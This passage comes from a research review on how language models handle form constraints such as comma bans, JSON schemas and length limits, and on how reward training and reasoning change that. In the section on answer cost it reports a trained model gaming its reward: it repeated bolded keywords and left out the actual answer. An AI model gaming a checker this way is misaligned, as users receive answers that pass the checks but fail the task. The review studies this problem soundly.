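Writing without commas is hard, but few answers need a semicolon, so difficulty can't explain the 41.5% loss from banning semicolons. The ban itself seems to change what kind of answer the model writes. Perhaps the model treats an odd style rule as a sign that the user wants something plain and short.

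The answers lost information as well as words. In a sample of 192 pairs, the answers written under a ban kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the originals. Ten human raters who didn't know which answer was which also found large losses. Bigger models did no better, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 34.7%. The study didn't include any leading model from 2026.

Ordinary scoring can understate this loss of quality. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, their quality appeared to fall by 3.5%, but side-by-side comparisons showed a 23.4% loss. A test that checks only for commas would not detect the loss.

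### Is it a failure of planning?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that instruction tuning ties good answers to a few fixed templates. If a rule disrupts the template, the model plans a short answer even though it can write a full one. They offer three pieces of evidence.

Base models, which lack this tuning, showed no consistent loss of comprehensiveness under the same bans. The change was −8% for Llama, +7% for Qwen and −11% for Mistral. However, the base models' scores had less room to fall, because GPT-4o rated their unrestricted answers at about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned versions.

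The researchers also let each tuned model answer freely and then rewrite its answer without commas or without "the". The rewritten answers were 59% as long as the free ones for Qwen, 91% for Mistral and 96% for Llama, while answers written under the ban from the start were 13%, 52% and 49% as long. So the models can write long answers that obey these rules. But the rewrite prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked, and this may account for part of the difference.

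Finally, a linear formula predicted an answer's length from the model's internal state just before it began writing. It explained between 51% and 94% of the variation and worked best for the models that lost the most, but it failed on base models. This fits the idea that a tuned model's short answer is determined before it starts writing, but doesn't prove it. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and answers under a ban were much shorter, so a formula that only detected the ban would also predict length well.

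Telling Qwen2.5 7B to leave out openings such as "Certainly!" shortened its answers from 448 words to 113 and reduced their comprehensiveness by 40%. Users who try to remove extra content this way may lose content they wanted.

### Solved tasks that fail once there are constraints

Constraints can also make a model fail a task it has already solved. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this with a score they call SustainScore. They first collected problems that a model had solved. From each successful answer, they derived five constraints that the answer already met, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. If the answer had four sentences, for example, a constraint could ask for four sentences. They then gave the model the same problem with these constraints added:

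SustainScore = problems solved again with the constraints / problems solved without them

| Model | Mathematics | Questions needing several facts | Code | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

A score of 100% was possible, because the model had already shown that it could solve every problem while meeting the constraints, but none of the 21 models reached it. GPT-4.1 mini satisfied 91% of the constraints in IFEval, so a model that is good at following constraints can't necessarily follow them and solve the problem too.

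Some of this loss would occur without any constraints, because a model that solved a problem once, partly by luck, may fail on a second attempt. To check the effect of prompt length, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions without adding any rules. Six models solved 93% to 98% of these again, compared with 87% to 91% with the constraints. For mathematics, the constraints themselves therefore lowered the share solved by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

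The losses on code are much larger, but the study reports no such check for them. Some failures across the study were correct solutions that didn't meet the task's own output requirements. The constraints also covered method and keywords, so the score measures the effect of added rules in general, not of formatting alone.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether asking for JSON makes models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats tended to reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks but could improve it on classification, where a format can limit the model to the possible answers. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead found that format had no effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios, after using statistical methods to separate the effect of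 the format from that of the instructions.

*The Format Tax* (April 2026) partly supports both sides. Without constrained decoding, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 1 to 7 points. The loss came mainly from the request for a format. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it even without constrained decoding. But three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format.

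Two months later, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reported a huge loss for the same Haiku model. Fan gave models hard mathematics problems and asked for free reasoning, for prose covering a list of required points, or for JSON covering the same points:

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
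| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The two results for Haiku are compatible, because Fan's JSON had many nested fields and answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. Haiku hit that limit on 49% of its JSON answers. With a limit four times as high, it solved 84.0% of the problems, and with a simple schema that had one field for reasoning, its accuracy didn't drop. GPT-4o mini also did about as well with the simple schema as without one. But extra tokens didn't help it with the complex schema, so running out of tokens can't be the only cause.

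The schema also needs a place for the model to reason. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON containing only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 56% to 17%. Adding one field for reasoning raised it to 59%.

Fan concludes that a format hurts performance when a problem already takes most of a model's capacity. The evidence for the strongest models is thin. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a net loss of seven problems out of 133, which could be chance. The finding that the format did not hurt Sonnet 4.6 is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the complex schema, the model scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes these scores to a change in the provider's service and kept the earlier results.

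Both 2026 studies recommend letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. In Fan's test, this recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. In *The Format Tax*, a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. The remaining disagreement is therefore about particular conditions. A simple format with room for reasoning reduces recent models' accuracy only slightly, while a complex one can greatly reduce the accuracy of weaker models.

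Structured formats may also make answers slightly less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for one-word choices, such as the name of a tree, in prose and in a structured format. In the structured format, the models gave common answers somewhat more often, but only six of the 44 changed significantly when considered individually.

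## What further training and reasoning change

Language models may break form constraints because they write one token at a time and can't go back to fix a mistake. Or they may be able to follow these constraints but have learned habits that interfere. Further training can help separate the two explanations. If a little training on form constraints removes most of the gap between how well models follow form and content requirements, the gap isn't built into language models. Letting a model reason before it answers is a similar test, because it gives the same model a chance to use abilities it already has.

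### Training with checkable rewards

A common method of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, called GRPO, repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program counts the constraints that each answer satisfies. This count is the answer's reward.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for that prompt.
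4. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, write the comparison in the third step as

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers to the sky prompt, which has four constraints:

| Answer | Constraints satisfied | Advantage |
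| --- | --- | --- |
| The JSON object alone | 4 | +1.26 |
| A JSON object with 60 Spanish words | 3 | +0.63 |
| The JSON object with an English introduction and closing note | 1 | −0.63 |
| A long English explanation without "atmósfera" | 0 | −1.26 |

Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, but some of its own attempts must earn a higher reward than others. If all four answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The program doesn't check whether the explanation is right, so a JSON object containing only the word "atmósfera" would earn the full reward.

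### Closing the gap with 7,906 prompts

Ye and colleagues trained six models this way on 7,906 prompts, which they made by the same process as their test prompts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, the version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1 output, and Qwen3 8B and 14B, with each Qwen3 model trained once with reasoning and once without. Each model went through the prompts once and wrote 32 answers to each prompt.

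| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Average of all six, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 80.1% | 95.2% | 84.3% | 94.6% |
| Format | 64.7% | 92.2% | 68.8% | 88.9% |
| Language | 44.3% | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.1% |
| Length | 49.6% | 93.4% | 63.9% | 92.9% |

On average, the gap between content and length constraints shrank from 20 points to 2. Models followed language constraints more often than content constraints, and they followed format constraints least often.

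Llama 3.1 8B also improved quickly. It satisfied every constraint on 36% of the test prompts at the start of training and on 78% a seventh of the way through. A model probably can't learn an entirely new ability that fast, so the training likely drew largely on what the model could already do.

All the length constraints in this study are maximums, minimums or ranges, which a model can satisfy by aiming well inside the limit, so the length result doesn't show that the models learned to count precisely. In the LARFT study, a reward for exact lengths also helped small models considerably, but their scores stayed well below the maximum score.

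The test also resembled the training closely, with the same types of rule in similar wording. IFEval is a better check of whether the models learned something more general:

| Model | Ye and colleagues' test, before | After | IFEval, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 88% | 71% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 33% | 82% | 62% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% | 87% | 82% | 87% |
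| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 61% | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60% | 86% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B with reasoning | 64% | 86% | 87% | 87% |

(All figures are the share of prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint, under strict scoring.)

The models had less room to improve on IFEval, but training also eliminated a smaller share of their failures there. It eliminated 46% for the DeepSeek-trained model, at most 28% for the others, and none for Qwen3 14B with reasoning, compared with between 58% and 81% on the researchers' own test. Much of what the models learned was therefore specific to the rules they had practiced. The remaining IFEval failures may also have been unusually hard to eliminate, since developers had already trained these models on similar rules.

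### Rules the model has never practiced

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training carries over to new rules. They trained models on the 25 types of constraint in IFEval and 29 new ones, then tested them on the 58 other types in IFBench, a benchmark they created. One of the models they started with was Tülu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already had instruction tuning and preference training.

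| Constraints | In training? | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, keywords | yes | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFEval, length | yes | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFEval, letter case | yes | 82.9% | 92.0% |
| IFEval, layout | yes | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| IFBench, format | no | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, words | no | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, sentences | no | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, counts | no | 45.3% | 53.1% |

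Tülu's overall score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so the training helped with unfamiliar rules. But the same researchers wrote the new training rules to cover skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting, so the model had already been trained on many of the skills that IFBench tests.

Other experiments in the study show how narrow the learning can be. In one, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, among other rules, was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range did at least as well as one trained only on the test range, so varied numbers seem to help a model learn the rule itself.

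Pyatkin and colleagues also left one category of IFEval rules at a time out of training. Leaving out length or keywords reduced the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or layout hardly affected it, possibly in part because the model was already good at layout. Keywords are mostly a matter of content, so some content requirements also need direct training.

The training method also mattered. The researchers trained the same Tülu model on the same prompts with GRPO and with preference training, which used pairs where the preferred answer satisfied every constraint and the other broke at least one. GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and preference training scored 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, so most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar rules.

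Models trained without the usual instruction tuning and preference training got the best results on unfamiliar rules. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained only with checkable rewards and prompted to reason first, scored 54.1% on IFBench, about ten points above Tülu. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differed in their earlier training and in how much they could write.

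Other studies combine programs with LLM judges. *VerIF* (2025) reports an IFEval score of 84.5% with both kinds of check and 74.7% with programs alone, even though IFEval contains only rules that programs can check. Ren and colleagues used programs for rules such as length and a trained reward model for rules such as style. They also adjusted the reward to the logic of the request, so if a prompt sets out steps in order, for example, failing an early step reduces the credit for later ones.

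Their six models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, gained between 2 and 25 points on IFEval. On three tests they had set aside as different from the training data, scores rose in 17 of 18 comparisons, but by no more than 9 points. The strongest model, Qwen3 8B, gained less than 3 points on each of these tests.

### The cost to the answer

Training a model to satisfy the checking program can make its answers worse. After training, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, the test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers dealt with the request itself, ignoring the constraints, and the original model's answers scored higher than the trained model's.

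In one extreme case, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and four other keywords. The model printed the keywords in bold over and over. Models usually break form constraints by adding extra content, but here the model left out the answer and kept the parts that earned a reward.

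To prevent this, the researchers added a preference model to the reward. If the program gave an answer any reward, the answer received a bonus of 1 when the preference model rated it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. This raised the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%, compared with 44.6% for the model trained on the program's reward alone. The mixed reward preserved answer quality but lost most of the gain on unfamiliar rules, at least after the 1,100 training steps they report.

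Ye and colleagues concluded that their training didn't harm general performance, but they tested only knowledge, mathematics and programming, so they wouldn't have detected worse writing. The results also varied more than that conclusion suggests. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B gained 8 points on a knowledge test and lost 10 on one of two programming tests.

Further training doesn't always lower the quality of responses. Ren and colleagues tested two of their models on AlpacaEval, and both improved, the larger from 26.7 to 30.3. Their reward included judgments of style and meaning, which may have made keyword stuffing less effective at raising it.

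### Whether attention explains the gains

Ye and colleagues attribute their models' improvement mainly to changes in attention. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information, and a feed-forward part, which processes it. The researchers measured how much training changed the parameters in each part relative to their original values. The attention parameters changed most, by similar amounts throughout the network.

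They also estimated how much each prompt token influenced the answer, and published pictures of the results for four models. After training, tokens such as "5 words" and "capitalized" had more influence, and irrelevant tokens had less.

Neither finding shows that attention caused the gains. A small change to some parameters can affect a model's behavior more than a large change to others. The pictures show only a few selected examples, and they compare different answers. If a trained model starts capitalizing every word, its answer will depend more on the word "capitalized", whichever part of the network learned the rule. Ye and colleagues didn't try the more direct test of putting only the trained attention parameters into the original model, then only the trained feed-forward parameters, to see which produced the gains.

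Ren and colleagues also found that trained models attended more to constraints and to the words that connect them logically. This is the same association in other models, but they did not test whether it is causal.

An experiment by Rana provides causal evidence about attention for one kind of rule, though it didn't study training. Rana told Qwen2.5 7B to avoid a word, then replaced parts of its internal state with those from a run without the ban. The ban took effect mostly in the last third of the network, where attention lowered the probability of the banned word while the feed-forward parts raised it. When the model broke the rule, the feed-forward parts raised the probability more and attention lowered it less. But the amount of attention to the ban didn't distinguish failures from successes.

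In the SustainScore study, Qi and colleagues found that models attended more to the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones, especially near the end. They suggest that too much attention to constraints interferes with solving the task. More attention to a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model will follow it.

### When reasoning training weakens obedience

Training that improves reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* introduced MathIF, a test of 420 math problems with one to three constraints each, such as "refrain from the use of any commas". Qwen3 14B, the best of the 23 reasoning models it tested in 2025, satisfied every constraint on 50.7% of the problems.

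The researchers also trained several models on mathematics and measured their obedience before and after. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Training | Problems with every constraint satisfied | Average mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 13.6 |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1 |
| The same, then rewards for correct solutions | 7.6% | 32.8 |
| Rewards for correct solutions only | 10.5% | 28.4 |
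| The same, plus a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8 |

None of this training rewarded the model for following constraints, so the results show only that models can get worse at following them without that reward. They don't show that reasoning conflicts with following constraints. Ye and colleagues' results support this narrower conclusion. The DeepSeek-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B satisfied fewer format constraints than the original (50% against 65%), but it satisfied 84% after training with checkable rewards.

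A second explanation is that long reasoning separates the user's rule from the answer. In MathIF, models followed constraints less often when their reasoning was longer. Harder problems need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this result. But the researchers also forced a small model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it satisfied.

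Repeating the constraints after the reasoning raised the share of problems on which Qwen3 32B satisfied every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered the share it solved correctly from 70.0% to 63.8%. So with a reminder, the model could follow many of the rules it had otherwise broken.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss. Telling models to reason step by step lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed (90.6% to 90.2%).

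A reading of the answers showed that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use a rare letter often enough. But it also led them to break other form requirements. Sometimes they added explanations and translations, which put English into answers that should have been entirely in another language, and sometimes they concentrated on the content and forgot a word limit.

Li and colleagues also report that models gave less attention to the constraints after reasoning, and that the drop was larger when reasoning did harm. Some drop is unavoidable because a model divides a fixed total of attention among all preceding tokens, and reasoning adds many. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and success, which also counts against distance as a general explanation.

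### When reasoning helps

More recent models benefit considerably from reasoning on ComplexIF, the November 2026 test with IFBench's rules. Xu and colleagues changed only the reasoning setting and the sampling settings that the developers recommend for it:

| Model | Reasoning | Tasks with every constraint satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B | off | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | on | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | off | 22.3% |
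| Qwen3.5 27B | on | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | low | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | medium | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | high | 23.1% |

Reasoning improved the Qwen3.5 models by 12 and 15 points, while moving from the 4B model to the 27B one without reasoning added about 7. But reasoning also increased their average response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, including the reasoning itself.

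These gains are consistent with MathIF's training results, because MathIF compared models before and after training on mathematics, while ComplexIF compared the same models with reasoning on and off. A developer can train a model both to reason and to follow instructions, and the model can then use its reasoning to plan a response that follows the rules.

Results can also depend on the sampling settings. When Xu and colleagues always picked the most probable token, Qwen3.5 9B got stuck repeating itself while reasoning and ran out of tokens on 73% of the tasks. With the recommended settings, this happened on only 2%. Li and colleagues also always picked the most probable token, which may have caused some of the harm they found. MathIF's main test used random sampling, so its low scores need another explanation.

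### Counting improves, exact form suffers

The kind of rule also matters, as Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, found by switching reasoning on and off in nine models from the Qwen3 and Hunyuan families. On IFEval the average effect was small. The share of prompts with every constraint satisfied fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points for the five Qwen3 models, while three of the four Hunyuan models improved slightly and one didn't change. But between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse, and the changes followed a pattern:

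| Rules | Examples | Change for Qwen3, in points | Range for Hunyuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and planning | Number of words, how often a letter appears, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact form | No commas, all lowercase, language of the answer, exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Other | Required keywords, banned words, JSON, number of bullet points | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

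Senthil Kumar defined the groups partly from the Qwen3 results, so the pattern there is expected. The Hunyuan results are the real test because the groups were already fixed. All four models showed the same pattern.

Differences in the types of rules tested can explain much of the conflict in the evidence. ComplexIF uses many rules about counts, ratios and positions, which a model can work out before it answers. IFEval mixes such rules with bans and exact endings, so the gains and losses from reasoning nearly cancel out. The models also had more room to improve on ComplexIF because they passed far fewer of its tasks without reasoning.

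Part of the harm to exact form comes from longer answers, which have more places for a stray comma or capital letter. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other, the loss for exact form shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8. This comparison kept only 43% of the pairs and excluded those in which reasoning had changed the length most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from length.

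Another experiment suggests that switching reasoning on affects some answers before the model starts reasoning. Senthil Kumar took rules that the model followed only with reasoning on or only with it off, and copied part of its internal state, as it stood after reading the prompt, from the successful run into the failed one. At least one such copy fixed the failure in 52% of exact-form cases but only 31% of counting and planning cases. The benefit for planning therefore probably depends more on the reasoning itself. Copying the attention parts worked about as well as copying the feed-forward parts, which is another reason to doubt that attention alone explains whether a model follows instructions.

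### Whether reasoning helps form more than content

Ye and colleagues' original test gives the best comparison of form and content, because it includes the same three Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. These are the changes in points when they reasoned:

| Constraint | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | +1.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Format | −1.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +1.3 |
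| Language | +4.7 | +2.6 | +12.0 | +6.4 |
| Length | +2.7 | +6.5 | +6.2 | +5.1 |

Reasoning clearly helped models follow length and language requirements, but it hardly helped with content. Content scores still had room to improve, since training later raised them to about 95% for the 8B and 14B models. Including a keyword probably requires little planning, so reasoning doesn't help much. Senthil Kumar also found that reasoning improves adherence to word counts but barely affects the use of required keywords.

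Ye and colleagues found that reasoning improved results in their language category, which includes letter case, but Senthil Kumar found that it made the same family of models worse at keeping to one case or one language. Many of Ye and colleagues' prompts also set a low word limit or included solved examples, which may have left fewer chances for mistakes, but neither study tested this. ComplexIF doesn't resolve this disagreement because Xu and colleagues ran their reasoning comparison only on the program-checked tasks.

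After Ye and colleagues' training, reasoning no longer gave Qwen3 an advantage. The 8B model satisfied every constraint on 87% of the test prompts without reasoning and 84% with it, and the 14B model did so on 86% either way. Both models followed length constraints at least as well without reasoning. Training a model on ordinary limits can evidently replace the planning that reasoning provides, so the model needs fewer tokens to meet them.
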